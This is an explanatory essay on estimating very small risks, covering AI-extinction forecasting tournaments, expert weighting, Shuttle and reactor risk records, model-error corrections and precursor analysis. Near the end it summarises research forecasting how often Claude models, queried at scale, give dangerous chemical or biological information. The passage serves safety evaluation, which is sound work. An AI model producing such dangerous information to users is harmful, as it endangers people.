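The correlation could also be zero if skill carried over perfectly. Suppose the true risk is 1%, the best forecasters all say 1%, and the worst are split evenly between 0.1% and 10%. Both groups have the same average estimate on a logarithmic scale, so accuracy and estimated risk are uncorrelated. A better test would check whether accurate forecasters' estimates were less spread out. Even if they were, those forecasters could agree with one another and all be wrong.

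Participants often agreed on the short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the long-run risks those questions were meant to predict, as Morris (2023) observes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute. The institute later brought together 22 people who were evenly split over the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, with a typical estimate of 25% in one half and 0.1% in the other. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the best question they found to close the gap by about one percentage point.

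The misses on AI are some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for AI extinction, but they explain only part of the disagreement with the experts. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose about fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%, but the experts' median rose from 2% to 6% and was still six times higher.

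Older forecasts give slightly more encouraging evidence of long-range skill. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every subject. This suggests that knowledge can help people forecast decades ahead, at least for the kind of event that has already happened several times.

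### Putting a number on a tiny risk

A forecaster may also have a sensible view of a risk but express it badly. According to Morris, people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. A forecasting question draws attention to the event, so it may raise the probability the forecaster gives.

The probability scale also biases estimates upward when the true value is near zero, because errors have far more room above it than below. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an "end-of-scale effect". Suppose that people who believe a risk is 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to report a number ten times too high (0.1%) or ten times too low (0.001%). Their average answer would be about 0.05%, five times what they believe. The tournament used medians, which are less vulnerable to this, but a median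 is still biased if most people err in the same direction.

Percentages may make matters worse because people tend to use them as a vague scale from "unlikely" to "likely". Karger describes an interviewer who asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then answered about 15%.

The institute found a huge effect of this kind in a survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed people from the same sample example probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". Their medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction, which are 750,000 and 600,000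 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the first median is 500 times above a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the second is 1,500 times below it.

The drop can't all be attributed to asking for odds, because the institute also added the examples. When it removed the least likely examples in later work, several people picked the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. The lower answers are also not necessarily more accurate. If the superforecasters and experts are roughly right about asteroids and other natural causes, these alone carry a risk of about 1 in 25,000, which is some 600 times the public's new estimate for all causes combined.

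Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities, so the change of format would probably affect them less. Nobody had tried the new format on them when Karger gave the interview. If it divided the AI experts' 3% estimate by 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, the result would be 1 in 20,000, which meets the limit.

Comparisons can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that dangerous allergies were probably more common than lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because she knew something about both dangers. She would have had much less knowledge to use in comparing lightning with an AI catastrophe.

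Laboratory research offers little guidance because most experiments on "rare" events use probabilities of 5% or more. The institute has started its own experiments, led by Pavel Atanasov, which ask people about unlikely events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and vary the form of the question. After a few hundred participants, some forms were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would last. The institute also planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they judge such probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. Its summary of the 2025 accuracy results still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

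Karger hopes to move gradually from these questions to harder ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time, where today's frequency is relevant but less reliable. That could show how quickly accuracy declines as the base rate becomes a poorer guide. It would still not cover events with no base rate, and *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a defence of superforecasting, concedes that it is unclear how much the method's training and teamwork improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

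### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

Engineers and safety agencies often need estimates long before an outcome could test them. One method they use is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft. The analyst asks each expert seed questions from her field, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert can expect one true answer below her lowest value, nine in each of the two ranges between her values and one above her highest value.

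The accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would, by bad luck, depart from this pattern at least as much as she did. If sᵢ is the share of true answers in each of the four ranges and pᵢ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

for N questions, and looks up the probability of a value at least this large in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are the scores of three imaginary experts:

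| Expert | Answers in each range, from lowest to highest | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The analyst multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and excludes experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst then uses the products as weights to average the experts' answers to the question of real interest. If all three experts give equally narrow ranges, A gets about nine times B's weight and C gets almost none.

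Researchers set these weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest, because testing on the same questions would overstate how well the weights perform. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. On a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness, the weighted average beat a plain average of the experts in 26 studies. It did so because its ranges were about twice as informative, but its accuracy score was lower than the plain average's. A safety regulator might prefer the plain average's wider ranges, because a narrow range could exclude a dangerous true value.

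Robert Clemen had earlier tested the weights by removing one seed question at a time, and found no clear advantage for them. Cooke's defenders reply that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight on that same question.

A more basic criticism is that an expert's score can depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst chooses. If the analyst replaced two of the questions that B missed, one at each end, with two that fell in her middle ranges, her score would rise from 0.10 to 0.62. Experts who know their field's published statistics may also do well on the seeds without being any better at judging something new.

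The classical model has an advantage for small risks because an expert can give a range for a failure rate, and the analyst can use the known failure rates of similar equipment as seeds. Twenty seeds can test at least roughly whether an expert's 90% ranges contain the true rate about 90% of the time, even when the rates are near 1 in 10,000. This works for a new reactor valve but not for an unprecedented catastrophe, which has no comparable known rates to use as seeds.

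### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring evaluates forecasts without known answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback about existential risk comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster scores higher the closer her estimate is to that of another group, whose forecasts she cannot see. If she expects that group to weigh the evidence well, she has a reason to weigh it carefully herself.

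Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answers, so the choice of that group is crucial. Someone predicting a random passer-by's answer to a difficult question might just say 50%. In an experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 1,500 members of the public forecast short-run questions. A third had no reward for accuracy, a third earned money under a proper scoring rule once the outcomes were known, and a third earned money by predicting superforecasters' answers. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people on questions where superforecasters are already known to do well.

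In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% in the full groups. But this top fifth included only five AI experts. Although superforecasters did better on this measure overall, they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known from years of discussing forecasts together.

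Reciprocal scoring cannot correct an error that the whole group shares. If a forecaster reports r and the other group's median is m, a simple version of the rule gives her a penalty of

(r − m)².

This formula does not include the true probability. Suppose the panel says 0.1% because it has overlooked a way for an accident to happen, and one forecaster has noticed it and believes the risk is 5%. If she can't tell the panel, her best prediction of its answer is still 0.1%, and she loses money by reporting 5%. Forecasters in the tournament reported their own beliefs separately, which reduced this problem, but they earned no reward for those answers.

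The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how serious such an error can be. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the date it did. If the tournament had paid people only for matching the superforecasters, someone who correctly expected this result would have earned the most by also answering 2.3%.

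## Past disaster estimates and the chance that the model is wrong

When a whole panel makes the same error, it usually goes unnoticed until the outcome is known. A few hazardous systems have now run long enough for us to compare their records with the small probabilities that engineers, managers and analysts estimated beforehand.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to the official report on the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. He found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, he noted, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

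The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, counts 133 successful missions and two losses, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The probability of two or more losses was less than one in a million under management's estimate and about 39% under the engineers' estimate.

The engineers' figure fits the programme as a whole, but it may have been far too low for the early flights. NASA later used its most detailed risk model to estimate in hindsight the risk at each stage. According to a news report reproduced by collectSPACE, the estimates were 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. The flight record can't confirm these higher figures, because the probability of exactly one loss in those 25 flights was about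 19% under the reassessment and about 20% under the engineers' estimate. The case for the higher figures therefore rests almost entirely on the model.

NASA's managers went wrong partly by setting evidence aside. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. According to Jones, an early safety study found a similar record of failures, but NASA assumed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 for the boosters, based on "engineering judgment".

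Managers also misread earlier successful flights. On some of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case through a third of their radius. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. The erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint, so there was no reason to expect the erosion to stop at a third on the next flight.

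A better analysis would have improved the estimate of the shuttle's risk, but the estimate would still have been too low. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, took NASA's later model and removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment could have found at the time. The risk also changed over the years. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80%. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes.

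By 2009, NASA's model of Shuttle risk agreed with its flight record. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 85 per mission, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. But the agreement was not an independent test, because they had built both accidents into the model.

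### Nuclear reactors

Reactor engineers estimate how often each component fails and combine these estimates to calculate how often the reactor's core will be damaged. The first full study of this kind, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The actual frequency has been higher, but how much higher depends on what one counts.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed frequency |
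|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same plus three smaller meltdowns | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| The same six, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |

The first row comes from Benjamin and colleagues, and the other two come from Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2013) gives a still higher observed frequency, 1 in 1,450, compared with an industry estimate of 1 in 50,000.

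On the most lenient count, which is three core melts, bad luck might explain why the record is worse than the 1975 study's estimate. The study's rate implies an average of 0.75 core melts in 15,000 reactor-years, with a 4% chance of three or more and about a 1 in 7,000 chance of six or more. Raju prefers to count eight, with the Fukushima reactors counted separately because each also adds its own operating years to the total. That is reasonable for measuring a frequency, but the same tsunami struck all three reactors, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The comparison is also unfair in one respect, because the study concerned American reactors and only one of the three famous accidents, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States.

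Raju mainly disputes the much lower figures for newer designs. Areva estimated one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for its reactor, Westinghouse one in 2 million, and Indian officials one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Using the accident record and a simple model with a constant accident rate, Raju calculates a probability of only 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is as low as the Kudankulam estimate. Because most of the accidents happened in older reactors, he also tries a model in which safety improves exponentially over time, and still finds the manufacturers' figures almost impossible to reconcile with the record. He has good grounds for distrusting them. But the 4 × 10⁻²⁴ figure is valid only if his model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is surely greater than that.

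More recent experience is somewhat reassuring. By the end of 2024, the industry had accumulated about 20,200 reactor-years (IAEA, 2025), nearly 5,000 more than Raju's total, without another core meltdown. If the rate were still 1 in 1,906, the chance of no meltdown over those additional reactor-years would be only 7%. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) likewise finds that costly nuclear accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but also that Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the total damage from 174 accidents since 1946. A fall in the number of accidents may therefore be weak evidence about the worst ones.

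The low predictions depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. In 1966 General Electric reasoned that each of a reactor's three main safety systems would fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied these rates to get a one-in-a-million annual chance of catastrophe. Raju illustrates the problem with Fukushima's 13 backup generators. If each had a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion, yet the tsunami disabled 12 at once. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies a related assumption, that the events which start an accident are independent of the current state of the reactor's protections.

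Risk analyses also left out some causes of accidents. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, a possibility the 1975 study had not considered. At Chernobyl, operators made errors outside the scope of existing risk analyses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later study of five American plants, *NUREG-1150*, advised caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because uncertainties remained in the method. The 1975 study was still useful for finding weaknesses, even if its overall estimate was wrong. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with identifying weaknesses that later led to the Three Mile Island accident.

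### Mortgage securities

The financial crisis that began in 2007 tested a different set of small probabilities. Banks had bundled mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pay investors in a fixed order, so the safest slice loses money only if a large share of the underlying loans go bad. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted share. Top-rated bonds backed directly by mortgages did much better.

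Such an estimate can fail even when the forecasts for individual loans are calibrated. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top slice loses money if more than 15 of them default. If the loans are independent, the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose instead that house prices have a 10% chance of falling, and that each loan has a 32% chance of default if they fall and a 2% chance if they don't. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the top slice now loses money about 1 time in 10. Someone who checked the 5% forecast against loans from many different periods would still find it accurate.

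The agencies allowed for some correlation between loans, but they estimated it from decades without a large nationwide fall in house prices. By 2006, lenders were also making riskier loans than those in the data.

### Estimates that held up

These failures are famous because they ended in disaster, which makes them a biased sample of low risk estimates. For example, 1,000 hazards might each have an estimated annual risk of 1 in 10,000. If the estimate is right for 990 of them and the true risk for the other ten is 1 in 100, we can expect about one disaster from each group over ten years. Someone who studied only the disasters might conclude that half of all such estimates were a hundred times too low, when only 1% were.

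Feynman's own judgement about booster rockets held up fairly well. He thought a failure rate below 1 in 100 was achievable with special care, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. Each Shuttle had two boosters, and one failed out of the 270 that flew. This is weak confirmation, since even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have given a 24% chance of at least one failure. However, his estimate started from the record of thousands of flights by similar rockets.

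Some disaster estimates have been much too high. Jones describes a NASA analysis that gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of success. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon did so, and no astronaut died in space. NASA's administrator feared such numbers would do "irreparable harm" and stopped the risk analysis. Jones considers that decision the root cause of the Shuttle's dangerous design. He also thinks awareness of the danger made Apollo's engineers more careful, so the estimate may have been wrong partly because they responded to it.

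Comparing estimates can also reveal large errors without a disaster. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Whatever the true risk is, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

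### Adding the chance of a flawed argument

These cases all involve model error, the possibility that the argument or model behind an estimate is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk *given that the calculation is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then the probability that someone should use is

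P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The formula gives

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation by far would be a flaw in the report.

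Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. When Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, his theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The explosion had a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A simple mismatch between imperial and metric units, which is an error of calculation, cost NASA a Mars probe in 1999. If an argument has a 99.9% chance of using an adequate theory, a 99% chance of then using an adequate model and a 99.9% chance of correct calculations, its chance of being sound is

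0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 98.8%.

To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. To estimate how often people make arithmetic errors, they use hospital records, where about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. People who assess catastrophic risks probably have more time to check their work, so they suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. They also cite a survey of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results.

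These rates are only a rough guide. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher. But most of the mistakes in the *Nature* survey were rounding or transcription errors, which would seldom change a conclusion about whether an experiment is safe. A risk assessor needs the rate of errors large enough to change the conclusion, and nobody has measured that.

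### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would create "strangelets", clumps of a hypothetical form of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and that stars have survived them. An influential paper used this reasoning to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

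In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument had mistakenly ignored the anthropic shadow described earlier. They corrected for this effect and found an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. The experts who had approved the collider had therefore missed a gap in their main argument, although the gap did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

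The next dispute was over whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. A 2008 safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If there is even a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, it hardly matters whether the calculated figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, because almost all of the risk comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

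Ord and colleagues calculated how low the chance of disaster would have to be if the safety argument was flawed. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1-in-10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

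### Guessing the risk in the flawed case

Critics can object that the correction replaces one untested number with another. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the chance of disaster is if the safety argument fails. In their one-in-a-billion example, changing that guess from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the final answer to 1 in 10,000. If the risk would be one in a billion even with a flawed argument, the final answer stays at one in a billion.

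The objection is especially strong for the colliders. A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, and most experiments pose no threat to the planet, whether or not anyone has written a sound safety report. A physicist could reasonably put the risk of disaster, if the argument is flawed, far below 0.15%. But she would need to give a reason that doesn't depend on that argument, and others could then check it.

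Giddings and Mangano give reasons of this sort. They first argue that any black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But as with the redundant software described earlier, independence is doubtful when the same people rely on the same physics. If a flaw in one argument meant a 10% chance of a flaw in the other, the chance that both are flawed would be 1 in 10,000.

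Historical data can also replace the guess. Benjamin and colleagues compare the total early risk of several systems with the part that came from known causes. The total was about 10 times the known part for the Soyuz family of rockets, 3 times for the Atlas, and between 4 and 10 times for nuclear reactors. The two were about equal for the Delta, whose designers had replaced the parts that failed in an earlier rocket. An assessor could multiply her estimate by such a ratio, but the result may still be too low when the estimate is extremely small, because engineers can make the known risks as small as they like on paper without reducing the unknown ones. Multiplying one in a billion by ten, for example, gives only one in 100 million.

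### When the correction changes little

The formula can be rearranged to show how far it moves an estimate:

change = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

The change is small relative to the original estimate if that estimate is fairly large, if a flaw is extremely unlikely, or if a flaw would barely affect the risk. The table uses the same two 1-in-1,000 figures as before.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Corrected risk |
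|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |

Some small probabilities can be trusted. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. The operator calculates the odds of a jackpot by counting combinations and can check them against the number of winners over millions of tickets. The correction also gives no reason to avoid trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. Some unknown flaw in physics might make dropping it catastrophic, but it might equally make *not* dropping it catastrophic, so the two possibilities cancel out.

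They also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million makes the overall risk about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Whether a project meets a legal risk limit of 1 in 10,000 can depend on the guess about how high the risk is if the argument behind the calculation is flawed. A project with a calculated risk of 1 in 20,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flawed argument has a total risk of about 1 in 19,600 if the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, so it passes. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in 10, the total is about 1 in 6,700, and the project fails.

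## Checking rare outcomes through precursors and simulation

A regulator who does not want to rely on such a guess can look for evidence in more common events. A catastrophe without precedent may depend on equipment failures that engineers see every month, or resemble accidents that nearly became catastrophes. Using this evidence always requires an assumption about how the common events relate to the rare one.

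### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a chemical plant can release a toxic cloud only if the pressure in a tank surges, the relief valve then sticks, and the scrubber that cleans escaping gas also fails. The probability of a release is

P(surge) × P(valve sticks | surge) × P(scrubber fails | surge and stuck valve),

where the bar means "given". If these probabilities are 1 in 10 per year, 1 in 25 and 1 in 40, the product is 1 in 10,000 per year. Under the rule of three, supporting that figure directly would take 30,000 plant-years without a release. The separate steps are much easier to check. Engineers can test a few hundred valves and scrubbers in a workshop, and a regulator can score a forecaster's probabilities for each step.

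The formula is always correct, but the workshop tests measure how often valves stick and how often scrubbers fail separately, which are not the probabilities the formula uses. Suppose 1% of pressure surges come from a power cut that disables both the valve and the scrubber. If the valve still sticks in 1 surge in 25 overall and the scrubber still fails in 1 in 40, they fail together in about 1 surge in 96 instead of 1 in 1,000. The annual risk of a release is then about 1 in 960, ten times the calculated figure, although separate records for the valve and the scrubber would look exactly the same.

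Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often allow for it with a "beta factor", the share of failures they expect to affect all the redundant parts at once. If two valves each fail 1 time in 100 and beta is 10%, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Engineers usually estimate beta from past failures of similar equipment, so the estimate may miss a shared cause that has not yet produced a failure.

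Testing the valve and scrubber together during surges would reveal the dependence. About 3,000 surges without a joint failure would support a joint rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the engineers wait for natural surges, which come once in ten years, they need 30,000 years, as before. Breaking an accident into steps therefore saves time only if someone can trigger the early steps on purpose or justify treating the steps as independent. The product also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as a crack in the tank.

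### Counting near misses

Sometimes the early steps of an accident happen without the rest. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has searched reports from American reactors for events that could have led to core damage. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the conditional probability that the remaining protections would have failed too. They count an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid down to its thin inner lining. No accident followed, but the Commission put the conditional probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

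Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate:

core damage rate ≈ (sum of the conditional probabilities) / (reactor-years observed).

If 1,000 reactor-years produced ten precursors that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a core melt, and one that had a 1 in 100 chance, the estimated core-melt rate would be 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 50,000 reactor-years, even with no core melts in the data. This method uses far more information than the record of actual meltdowns. But the observed failures replace the model only for the part of the accident that happened. The conditional probabilities for the rest come from the same kind of risk models that did poorly against the meltdown record, so an overlooked common cause would make them too low.

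The sum can also be too high. Suppose that reactors lose their normal cooling 100 times in 1,000 reactor-years, that the backup then fails 1 time in 100, and that the final reserve also fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of core melts is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. In a typical period, the backup works 99 times and fails once. If analysts give each of the 99 successes the 1-in-10,000 chance that both protections might have failed, those events add 0.0099 to the sum. The one backup failure adds another 0.01, so the total is about 0.02, twice the expected number. The analysts would get the right answer by counting every loss of cooling at 1 in 10,000, or by counting only the backup failures at 1 in 100.

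A company that hides its near misses will appear safer than one that reports them all. If a company repairs the cause of each near miss, it may be safer than its past record suggests. With a new technology, there may also be no agreed model of how an accident would unfold, in which case nobody can say how close a near miss came to becoming one.

### Forecasting the worst query

Language models are well suited to studying these methods because a tester can query them many thousands of times and choose the starting conditions. Here the rare event is an undesirable output. It may be rare because few queries produce it, or because the model samples its words partly at random, so the same query produces it only occasionally.

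*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's "elicitation probability" as the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is usually above zero, even for a query that has produced only safe answers. The highest elicitation probability among the queries in a large deployment will probably exceed the highest in a small test, and the paper's method predicts by how much.

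They convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If a share 1/n of queries have a score above ψ, then

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

for large n. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line to a larger n.

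On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1 in a million, and the worst 0.1% have probabilities above 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase multiplies −ln p by about two thirds. The next two values are 6.1 and 4.1, so the method predicts a worst elicitation probability of about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 among 100,000.

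In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues measured how likely Claude models were to give specific pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one bad output. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

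| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline did badly because typical queries don't predict extreme ones well, just as forecasts calibrated for ordinary rain can be unreliable for extreme rain. It was also more dangerous because it underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

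An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for useful content, the average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were much larger and easier to measure.

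All these tests drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source, so the results are evidence about what happens when people send more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change, as they would if attackers learned from their failures.

### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by making the event more likely and then correcting for the change. Suppose someone wants to estimate the probability that a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row, which is about one in a million. She tosses a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and gets 20 heads in a row in about 12% of her attempts. The bias made each success 0.9²⁰/0.5²⁰ times as likely, so she counts it as 0.5²⁰/0.9²⁰, or 0.0000078, of a success. Her estimate is 0.12 × 0.0000078, or about one in a million, and 1,000 attempts are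 enough for a typical error of about 9%.

The method requires the altered process to cover every important way the event can happen. If it hardly ever produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may show no sign of the problem.

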